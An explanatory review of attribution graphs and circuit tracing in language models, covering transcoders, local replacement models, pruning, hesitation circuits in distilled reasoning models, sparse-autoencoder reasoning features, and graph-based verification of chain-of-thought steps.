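# Attribution graphs in reasoning models: whether their circuits can be traced, and why the circuits may change with small changes to the prompt

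## What an attribution graph is and what it can be asked about a reasoning model

An attribution graph maps the computation that led a language model to produce one piece of output on one prompt. Its nodes are the pieces of text in the prompt, the internal features active while the model processed them, and the candidate outputs. Each edge has a number that measures the direct effect of one node on another. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic developed its current form on a small research model in *Circuit Tracing*. When a small part of an attribution graph appears to account for a behaviour, researchers call that part a circuit.

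Reasoning models write a long stretch of intermediate text before they answer. It is unclear whether researchers can trace circuits in these models, and whether the same circuit reappears when someone adds or moves a word in the prompt. The answers depend heavily on how researchers build the attribution graph, because several steps of the construction hold for only one prompt.

### Tokens, layers and features

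A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token that might come next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Each token position in the network has its own list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes up through a stack of layers. Every layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information between positions. A head's attention pattern sets how much the current position receives from each earlier one, and a fixed matrix sets what the head carries across. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within a single position and applies a nonlinear function through thousands of neurons. Both kinds add their output to the residual stream. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM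 Feature Circuits*, the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so it can be split into their contributions.

Researchers split the model's computation into features, which are directions in its activations that they find by training a second network. Each feature is active on few inputs, and a person can often describe it in words, such as "Texas" or "a word that rhymes with *it*". Single neurons are poor units for this purpose because most of them respond to many unrelated concepts.

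Reasoning training changes a model's weights but not this architecture. Developers train an existing model further until it writes a long chain of thought before its final answer. They use either reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a correct answer, or reasoning transcripts from another model. The resulting model runs more forward passes between question and answer. A conventional model asked for a sum has to produce the first digit in the pass right after the question. A reasoning model may produce several thousand tokens first, and in each pass its attention heads can draw on all the text so far.

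### From transcoder to replacement model

MLPs make it hard to trace features through a network because thousands of nonlinear neurons lie between the features below and the features above. To address this, Dunefsky and colleagues trained a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the MLP's input-output behaviour. For an input x, the transcoder computes feature activations z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU turns negative values into zero, and then an output W_dec z + b_dec. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the MLP's own, plus a penalty on the total activation, which keeps most features at zero on any given token. Each feature has an encoder vector, which sets how strongly it responds to the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream when active. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, a small model without reasoning training, they found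 an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 randomly chosen transcoder features. They found one in 38 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that reconstructs activations rather than imitating a computation.

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" the per-layer graph shows a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and the cross-layer graph collapses them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph may be less accurate, because the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph hides it. The shape of a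 graph therefore depends on the choice of transcoder, even when the prompt stays the same.

Researchers also haven't settled whether transcoders are the best units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built attribution graphs directly from MLP neurons and scored them by how much of the influence on the output passes through interpretable nodes. At the usual number of active units, one published family of transcoders scored higher than the neurons and another did not.

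A replacement model is a copy of the original model with every MLP replaced by its transcoder reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model that had only been pretrained on text. With the largest of these, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still gives a figure of about 50%. Much of the gap comes from errors accumulating across layers, since each layer receives slightly wrong input from the layers below and adds an error of its own.

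A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining one particular output, so researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each true MLP output and its reconstruction, and add that difference back as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns, and the denominators used to normalise activations, at their values from the same run. The result reproduces the original exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stresses that it does so only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that both models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

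### Edges

With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold at which each feature switches on. Everything that flows into a feature is then a plain sum, and each edge has a simple formula:

edge from source to target = activation of the source × effective weight from source to target

The source's decoder vector reaches the target either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. The effective weight is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of what arrives along all these paths.

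Suppose, with invented numbers, that two features feed a target. The first has activation 4 and effective weight 0.5, so its edge is 2.0. The second has activation 3 and weight −0.2, so its edge is −0.6. An error node contributes 0.3. The target receives 2.0 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.7, which is above its threshold of 1, so it is active and appears in the graph. If a different wording of the prompt lowers the first activation from 4 to 2, the sum becomes 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. This is below the threshold, so the target drops out of the graph along with all its edges.

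The weight of 0.5 can change as well. Dunefsky and colleagues showed that when source and target sit at the same token position and no attention head lies between them, the weight is the product of a decoder vector and an encoder vector, both fixed after training. Between different positions, the weight also includes a factor from the attention pattern, which depends on the prompt. If an inserted word halves the attention from the target's position to the source's position, 0.5 becomes 0.25, even though the source feature is as active as before. The error term also differs between prompts, so comparing two graphs means comparing all of these quantities at once.

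Each node in the finished graph is an input token, an active feature, an error term or a possible output. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one.

### Pruning, grouping and testing

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. In the invented example, the edges of 2.0, −0.6 and 0.3 become shares of 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. To find a node's total influence on the output, they multiply the shares along each path from the node to the output and add up the products. If A is the matrix of shares, the influences are the entries of A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. They then keep the most influential nodes, enough to account for about 80% of the total influence, and prune the edges between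 them with a looser threshold of about 98%. This typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold.

Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary, but the choice greatly affects how many nodes remain. On one prompt about an acronym, a node threshold of 0.8 left 55 nodes, 0.9 left 137 and 0.95 left 236. If a feature ranks just inside the cutoff on one prompt and just outside it on a reworded one, the two circuits will appear to differ.

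Fifty-five nodes are still a lot to read, so researchers group similar ones by hand into supernodes. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG", three separate features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the three features go into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered every case. The simplified diagrams in published work therefore depend partly on human judgement.

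The last step is to test the graph on the original model. Researchers suppress a group of features, often by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Part of this test is almost certain to succeed because, with attention held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from the same weights used to calculate the edge. Checking whether effects further along the chain also appear is more informative. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing it. They also perturbed the local replacement model and the original in the same way. The two responded similarly one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over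 further layers, so short links in a graph have better support than long chains.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known graph comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It is not a reasoning model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model may have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it may have memorised a similar sentence.

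In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate a group of "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of the output "Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route through Texas.

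The interventions support the two steps. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" changed little, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. Replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt produced a similar graph, with "California" and "say Sacramento" in the corresponding places. When the researchers returned to the original prompt, switched off the Texas features and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

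The Oakland graph is a small piece of evidence for stability, because the diagram keeps its shape when one city is replaced with another. But the agreement is between groups of features assembled by hand, and Lindsey and colleagues changed only the city, not the rest of the sentence.

### The makers' stated limits

The Dallas example is a success that the researchers chose to show. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and even in those cases, they say, the graph captures a small fraction of the mechanism. Error nodes account for some of the failures. When the team gave the model a request for malicious software with the letters scrambled, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the team could not trace the origin of the features behind the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this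 to the unusual text, on which a transcoder is likely to perform poorly. A chain of thought full of half-finished calculations might be similarly difficult for a transcoder trained on ordinary prose.

A graph also leaves out features that are inactive because something suppressed them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that a familiar name switches off. The team found this suppression by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", since a graph of the Jordan prompt alone would not have shown it.

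Frozen attention is the limit that matters most for reasoning. The graph shows what information an attention head moved from one position to another, but takes as given where the head attended. For example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but doesn't explain why attention went to that word. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question leads back to the letter B without explaining why B is right. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

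Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic filled part of this gap within months, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). An attention score, before normalisation across positions, is a product of two residual streams: one at the position that receives information (the query) and one at the position that supplies it (the key). Both streams are sums of features, so the score splits into a sum over pairs of features. The researchers also compute how much each head contributed to each edge. In the Aunt Sally case, again in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the relevant heads respond when features for the name of an aunt or uncle match at the two positions. When the researchers removed that feature on the key side, in roughly 3 to 10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names. For the multiple-choice question, they found "correct answer"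 features that draw attention to the right option.

To keep track of individual heads in this extension, Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which makes the effects that pass through the MLPs nonlinear. They warn that the resulting edges may be uninterpretable or highly specific to the prompt, and prompt-specific edges would make it harder to study whether circuits are stable. Positions also compete for a head's attention, and the method does not automatically identify what kept a head from attending elsewhere. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2, a small, old model without reasoning training, until most of its attention connections disappear. Explaining 90% of the attribution then takes 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions, which makes the result much easier to read, but it describes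 an altered model.

### Asking about a chain of thought

An attribution graph explains one token. Suppose a reasoning model writes 2,000 tokens and then the answer "72". The graph for "72" treats the 2,000 tokens as part of the prompt. It can help determine whether the model computed 72 in the forward pass that produced it or copied it from earlier in the text, and which features were involved. It doesn't explain why the model wrote the preceding 2,000 tokens, because each came from an earlier forward pass with its own graph, and the software chose each one, often at random, from the likely tokens.

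The size of the graph also becomes a problem on long texts. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has on average 235 active features per token, so a 2,000-token text would produce about 470,000 feature nodes before pruning. For this reason, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source implementation for models of up to 14 billion parameters, lets users cap the number of nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* kept the 7,500 most influential nodes. Nobody knows in advance whether discarding the rest is harmless on a long text.

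Within these limits, researchers have drawn graphs for reasoning-trained models. Some use the written tokens as nodes instead of features, as *Tracing causal structure in LLM generated text* does with Qwen3-1.7B. Stability is harder to test in these models because inserting a word into the question can change the chain of thought as well as the circuit behind the answer. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to hold the written reasoning fixed in one comparison and let the model rewrite it in another.

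### Circuits for a whole task

In a joint account of replications by five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath and their co-authors describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers. Circuit discovery, an older line of work, looks for the general procedure. Researchers collect many prompts for one task, choose a measure of success, score the parts of the model and keep the highest-scoring ones. These parts are usually whole attention heads and MLPs, or the connections between them, and unlike features, they have no labels. Most experiments on whether circuits stay the same when a prompt is reworded use this approach, mainly on small models without reasoning training. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls a model's consistent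 use of one circuit "circuit stability".

The standard example is the indirect-object task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Researchers fill a sentence template with different names, places and objects, and measure how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one.

Researchers use patching to test whether a connection matters. They run the model on the prompt but replace the value along that connection with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as one in which Mary does the giving. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks from 4 to 1, the connection matters a great deal. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and deleting those whose replacement hardly changes the result. It needs a forward pass for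 every connection it tests, and even the smallest version of GPT-2 has tens of thousands of connections.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. Suppose a connection's value is 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and at the original prompt the lead falls by 0.5 for each unit the value rises. EAP estimates the effect of patching as (5 − 2) × (−0.5) = −1.5. This estimate is wrong if the slope changes between the two prompts, so EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope at several points between them. If the slopes are −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1, the average is −0.3 and the estimate is (5 − 2) × (−0.3) = −0.9. The two methods can rank connections differently and so produce different circuits for the same model and prompts.

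An attribution graph is computed for a single prompt, so it can preserve differences between prompts that averaging removes. A head with an effect of 2 on half the prompts and none on the rest has the same average effect as a head with an effect of 1 on every prompt. A circuit found by averaging over a whole task may therefore combine several circuits, and the model may not use the full combination on any one prompt.

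Researchers judge the finished circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when only the circuit can respond to the input. To measure this, they patch everything outside the circuit with values from corrupted prompts. If the lead for the right name is 4 in the full model, 0 in a fully patched model and 3.4 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 85%. Ameisen and colleagues' similar term, mechanistic faithfulness, refers instead to whether a replacement model responds to perturbations as the original does.

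Researchers often compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number of distinct connections across both. If each circuit has 10 connections and they share 6, there are 14 distinct connections and the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. Both circuits may still be 85% faithful, because faithfulness depends on the output, while Jaccard overlap depends only on which connections each circuit contains.

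The same count can be made for the features in two attribution graphs, but it is liable to be low because of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them. Larger transcoders tended to have narrower features.

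## The case that reasoning models have circuits that can be traced

Each token in a chain of thought comes from a single forward pass, so researchers can cut the text off at any point and draw an attribution graph for the next token. Certain behaviours also recur often within one chain of thought, so an explanation of one instance may apply to others. Reasoning training also appears to make sparse changes to the underlying model, which would leave fewer features to examine.

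Hesitation is the recurring behaviour that researchers have studied most closely. Partway through a solution, or right after stating an answer, a reasoning model writes "Wait" and then rechecks a step or tries another approach. This behaviour suits attribution graphs because a single token starts it, but that token has more than one use. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the final answer as a chain of thought grows, and sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after that probability jumps. The word typically extends or redirects the reasoning before the jump and tends to introduce a double-check after it.

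Counting the word "wait" is also a crude way to measure how often a model reconsiders. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a fixed list of phrases to compare how often models backtrack, and "wait" accounts for 87% of the matches among phrases that signal a reversal. The paper treats the count as a surface measure because nobody has yet checked it against hand-labelled revisions.

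Comparisons between reasoning models and their base models, the versions before reasoning training, suggest that this training changes little. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) computes a direction from a base model's activations at positions shortly before a text backtracks. Adding that direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model's activations did not. Apparently, the base model already had a relevant representation, and training connected it to backtracking.

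*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tests the same idea on nine pairs of base and reasoning models. The researchers sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result, and trained one vector per category that pushes the base model to write that kind of sentence. The base model then wrote solutions, and where the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. This hybrid recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning model for models trained purely by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for distilled models, which learn from another model's transcripts. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation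 teaches it new ones. This difference limits how far findings about one kind of model apply to the other, and the most detailed tracing so far was done on a distilled model.

### Tracing only what reasoning training changed

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, drew attribution graphs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by training an existing maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 800,000 samples from its much larger reasoning model R1. An ordinary transcoder would imitate each of the resulting MLPs in full. Hu and colleagues imitated only the difference that training had made. At each layer, their replacement model adds the output of a small transcoder, which they call an adapter, to the output of the base model's MLP:

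MLP output = MLP_base(h) + T(h)

Here h is the residual stream and T is the adapter, which has the same form as any other transcoder. Everything else, including attention, comes from the reasoning model. If training didn't change an MLP's behaviour on a token, the adapter doesn't need to add anything there, so its features can stay at zero.

Hu and colleagues trained only the adapters' weights, using 50,000 reasoning transcripts (about 380 million tokens). The adapters learned to match the reasoning model's output probabilities and residual stream, with the usual penalty on feature activation. Another part of the objective compares the models' predictions after activations from one pass through the remaining layers of the other. This encourages each adapter layer to work with the original layers, so that later adapters don't just compensate for the errors of earlier ones.

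The difference was much sparser than the MLPs themselves. The adapter that Hu and colleagues used for their graphs has 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, about 229,000 in total. On average, 1.4 are active per token, compared with 20 to 200 in a typical transcoder.

It is also fairly accurate. On text from the reasoning model, the base model's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 39.2% of the time. Combining the base model's MLPs with the reasoning model's attention reduced this to 28.5%, and adding adapters reduced it to between 9.2% and 13.6%, depending on how sparse they were. Even when the MLPs were retrained directly, the predictions differed 8.5% of the time. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to their transcripts, which came from a different reasoning model, QwQ-32B. When they trained adapters for QwQ-32B itself, the resulting model nearly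 matched QwQ-32B's accuracy on four benchmarks. QwQ-32B learned from demonstrations and then from reinforcement learning, so the method is not limited to distilled models. However, all the published graphs come from the 7B model.

The replacement model can write thousands of coherent tokens, so Hu and colleagues could remove a group of features and let the model write a whole new solution. This is a stronger experiment than those in most circuit studies, which remove a feature and look at the next token or a short continuation. However, about 8% of the replacement model's responses collapsed into repetition, compared with 0.2% of the original model's.

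In these longer runs, the model with the reasoning model's attention and the base model's MLPs averaged about 1,240 tokens per response and answered 29% of questions correctly across the four benchmarks. With the adapter, it averaged about 7,200 tokens and answered 55% correctly. Long reasoning therefore depends heavily on the MLPs, and the changes to attention are not enough to produce it by themselves. They may still be necessary, because the adapter always ran with the reasoning model's attention.

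Hu and colleagues had another language model classify the adapter's features from the texts that activate them most. It put about 48% under general language, 37% under technical content such as mathematics or code, and only 9% under behaviours typical of reasoning models. Removing the reasoning features shortened responses by about 4,400 tokens and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Removing the technical features shortened responses by about 1,200 tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Relative to their effect on accuracy, the reasoning features therefore affected length more than the technical features did.

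### The graph behind one "Wait"

The main graph comes from a problem in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The task is to find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. This means b + 7 must divide 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must also divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49. After about 1,100 tokens, the model had found both bases and correctly given their sum as 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait".

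Hu and colleagues' graph for this token differs from Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its only feature nodes are adapter features, so each represents something that training changed. Edges pass through the base model's MLPs, which have no nodes, so a single edge can include several layers of the base model's computation. The graph also has no error nodes, because it describes the adapter model, which generated the text itself. Applying the method to text from R1-Distill would require error terms wherever the two models differ.

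The largest contributions to "Wait" came from what Hu and colleagues call hesitation output features, which directly promote hesitation words. The few other adapter features that fed into these were template features, which are active only on the formatting tokens around the user's message and at the start of the model's response. The remaining input to the output features came from the tokens of the text, through the base model's parameters. Earlier hesitation words also contributed directly to "Wait", which is consistent with the base model continuing a pattern already in the text.

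The proposed answer, "70", contributed almost nothing. Hu and colleagues found no path from "70" to "Wait" through features that register a doubtful or confirmed result. If training had taught the MLPs to check answers, the graph should contain such a path. They also found no adapter features that seemed to express uncertainty or verify anything. The graphs were similar for a "Wait" in the middle of a solution and for one where the model noticed a typo in the question. They conclude that the learned change triggers hesitation reflexively, using representations that the base model already had.

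This leaves open whether the base model verifies answers. Its MLPs might detect that something needs checking and send that signal to the hesitation features, but the graph would show only an edge from some tokens to those features. The adapters also leave out changes to attention, which could affect how the model compares parts of the text.

In at least one reasoning model, attention carries out part of the verification. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning on CountDown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes out successive attempts and marks each as working or not. Of its 576 attention heads, 33 attended strongly to the target number when an attempt was correct. Switching off as few as three of them stopped the model from recognising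 a correct solution. Switching off the MLP components most associated with success made the model less confident, but it still usually marked the solution as correct.

Lee and colleagues found similar components in the base model and in a larger distilled version of R1. An adapter graph of a model like this could lack verification features even if the model was verifying its answers. But CountDown makes verification unusually easy, because the target is in the prompt and the model only has to compare two numbers. The AIME problem gives no number to compare with 70. Lee and colleagues also found that other ways of scoring the heads picked out different subsets that also disabled verification when turned off, so they describe the three heads as a critical component rather than a full circuit.

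### Removing and restoring the hesitation features

A graph for one token can't establish what causes hesitation in general. To find out, Hu and colleagues first searched the whole adapter for features of the same two kinds. They found 4,812 hesitation output features, defined as those with "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" among the ten tokens each promoted most. They also found 811 template features, defined as those with at least 80% of their strongest activations at one fixed position in the chat format. Together these make up about 2.5% of the adapter's features.

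Removing all 5,623 features cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of responses. Part of the drop in "wait" was to be expected, since Hu and colleagues chose most of the features because they promote hesitation words. The drop in length is more informative, as is a control in which changing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

Hu and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, starting from a model with the reasoning model's attention and the base model's MLPs and adding only the selected features. Template features alone produced 0.2 "waits" per 1,000 tokens, and output features alone produced 1.5. Adding both restored the full rate of 5.5 and about three quarters of the usual response length. The two classes therefore interact, as the graph suggested. Template features are active near the start of the text, so they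 can affect a "Wait" 1,000 tokens later only through attention heads, whose changes the adapter doesn't explain. Hu and colleagues describe the features as sufficient for hesitation, but this holds only in a model that already has the reasoning model's attention.

Behavioural evidence also suggests that the start of a response can affect what comes much later. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examines models trained on a mixture of step-by-step solutions and backtracking solutions from R1. Starting the chain of thought with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led these models to backtrack, write much longer responses and score better on mathematics. The positions Hu and colleagues checked for template features include the first token of the chain of thought, where such words would appear.

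The removal did not change accuracy on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, two sets of competition problems, or on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, even though AMC responses shrank from about 7,200 to 3,200 tokens. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics sets, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. AIME has only 30 questions, so the drop equals about two questions, averaged over ten attempts at each. That is too small to show that double-checking helps most on hard problems, though it would make sense if it did.

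Hu and colleagues also tested the original reasoning model by adding a partly reversed copy of the selected features to its activations. Its responses became shorter too, though its accuracy fell somewhat more than in the earlier experiments. This matters because those experiments changed only the adapter model, which could have produced hesitation differently from the original. The reversal was crude. The model became incoherent at full strength, so they used half strength.

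This is the best evidence so far that researchers can trace a circuit for a characteristic behaviour of a reasoning model. It combines an attribution graph with interventions over whole responses, in a model trained to reason. But it explains how the model produces "Wait" much more fully than how the model identifies a step as wrong. Because the model was distilled, it may have learned to produce "Wait" by imitating transcripts, and Venhoff and colleagues' results give some reason to expect a different circuit in a model trained only by reinforcement learning.

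### Reasoning features and the objection from wording

Other researchers have looked for features linked to reasoning without tracing the connections between them. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, used a crosscoder to study DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, another distilled reasoning model. A crosscoder learns one set of features that reconstructs the activations of two models, here the base model and the reasoning model, so researchers can see which features they share. The team estimated how much each of 32,768 features raised or lowered the probability of "wait" just before the word appeared, and examined the 50 strongest in each direction.

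The features that lowered the probability had more varied effects. When Troitskii and colleagues amplified them one at a time, the model returned to its original approach, expressed uncertainty or finished its answer. Amplifying features that raised the probability often produced only "WaitWaitWait". In a test on 100 mathematics problems, amplifying three of the features that lowered the probability left accuracy between 79% and 84%, compared with 81% without intervention, and lengthened responses by 21% to 39%. Amplifying one of the features that raised it reduced accuracy to 61%.

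These interventions show that individual features can change how the model reasons, but the detailed examples come from continuations of a single problem, and the crosscoder covers only one layer. Troitskii and colleagues say that building a circuit by connecting features across layers is still an open problem. Their suppressing features may also be a missing part of the hesitation circuit. Hu and colleagues defined that circuit by the words its features promote, so a feature that mainly prevents "Wait" would not have met their criteria.

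The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and learned its reasoning largely through reinforcement learning. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the first sparse autoencoders for R1, whose features include some for backtracking. Goodfire could sometimes change R1's behaviour by amplifying a feature, for example one that led it to answer quickly. This worked only after R1 had begun its chain of thought with an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English chains of thought begin with "Okay", and Goodfire suggests that R1 treats the opening as part of the prompt. This would fit with the template features in the distilled model, but Goodfire did not trace any circuits and describes the experiments as early work.

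A more general objection is that features like these may respond to the wording of reasoning text rather than the reasoning itself. A chain of thought contains more "wait", "but" and "let me" than ordinary prose, so a feature that detects those words will appear to detect reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this on six models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The other five had no reasoning training of the kind R1 received. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into the ordinary text, which contained no reasoning.

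Inserting words made between 45% and 90% of the features more active. In the distilled R1 model, the figures were 77% with one dataset and 59% with the other, or 46% and 25% when counting only large effects. For features that did not respond, Ma and colleagues had another language model search for counterexamples, either text without reasoning that activated the feature or paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate it. None of the 248 features they examined passed.

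Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why sparse methods might favour wording. Suppose that the activations on reasoning text have two parts. One is a cue that always lies in the same direction, such as the representation of "wait". The other has typical size b and is spread over n directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. A sparse autoencoder's training objective penalises feature activation with some strength λ. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of the spread-out part that survives is, on average, at most

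√(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

If λ/b is 0.2, this limit is 48% for 100 directions, 5% for 400 and 0.3% for 900. The cue is easier to keep because it is concentrated in one direction. This simplified model assumes that the autoencoder has already found the right directions, and includes only the effect of the penalty.

The objection weakens claims that a single feature represents reflection or self-correction. But Ma and colleagues' criteria are strict, because a feature fails if it responds to a phrase as well as to the reasoning that usually accompanies it. They acknowledge that reasoning could be distributed across many features, a possibility that matters more for circuits than for single features.

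This finding is less of a problem for the hesitation circuit. Hu and colleagues chose output features that promote particular words, and claim only that the features produce those words. They say that "reasoning features" is a convenient label and that they do not mean the features are causally important for genuine reasoning. The two results agree quite well. If training had mainly taught the model a style, we would expect both a feature that responds to wording and a reflex that produces "Wait" without examining the answer. That reflex would still be a traceable circuit, though a less interesting one than a circuit for checking sums.

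### Graphs of correct and incorrect steps

Another way to look for reasoning in attribution graphs is to compare the graphs of correct steps with those of mistakes. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which can write out its working when asked but is not a reasoning model. They chose it because the search and backtracking of reasoning models could obscure what happens in a single step.

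In circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV), a replacement model solves problems step by step. CRV builds an attribution graph for each step, prunes it, and summarizes the pruned graph as a list of numbers. Some are general statistics, such as the number of active features and the model's confidence in its next token. Others describe how active and influential the features are and which layers they are in. The rest describe how the nodes connect, including how densely and whether a few of them act as hubs. A classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of numbers accompany mistakes.

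Zhao and colleagues tested CRV on true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics word problems. A program could label every step in the first two sets as correct or incorrect. For GSM8K, they had a larger language model label the steps and checked many of its labels by hand. They compared CRV with ten other methods, which used either the model's output probabilities or its hidden activations. The scores below give the chance, in per cent, that a method ranks a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 50.

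| Test set | Best alternative | CRV trained on the same task | CRV trained on one other task | CRV trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 58.8 | 75.9 | 45.8 to 61.6 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 55.1 to 69.6 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K | 62.6 | 70.2 | 44.4 to 57.0 | 70.6 |

CRV beat every alternative when it was trained on the same kind of problem it was tested on. It would still be a poor error detector in practice on word problems. If it were set to catch 95% of the mistakes in GSM8K, it would also flag about 80% of the correct steps. For arithmetic, it would flag 37%. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument and say it takes too much computation for routine use.

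The classifier transferred badly to new tasks. After training on logic, it did worse than guessing on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways inside the model. The poor transfer also means that CRV has not revealed a general sign of faulty reasoning. A classifier that works on one task may have learned something specific to that task's prompts.

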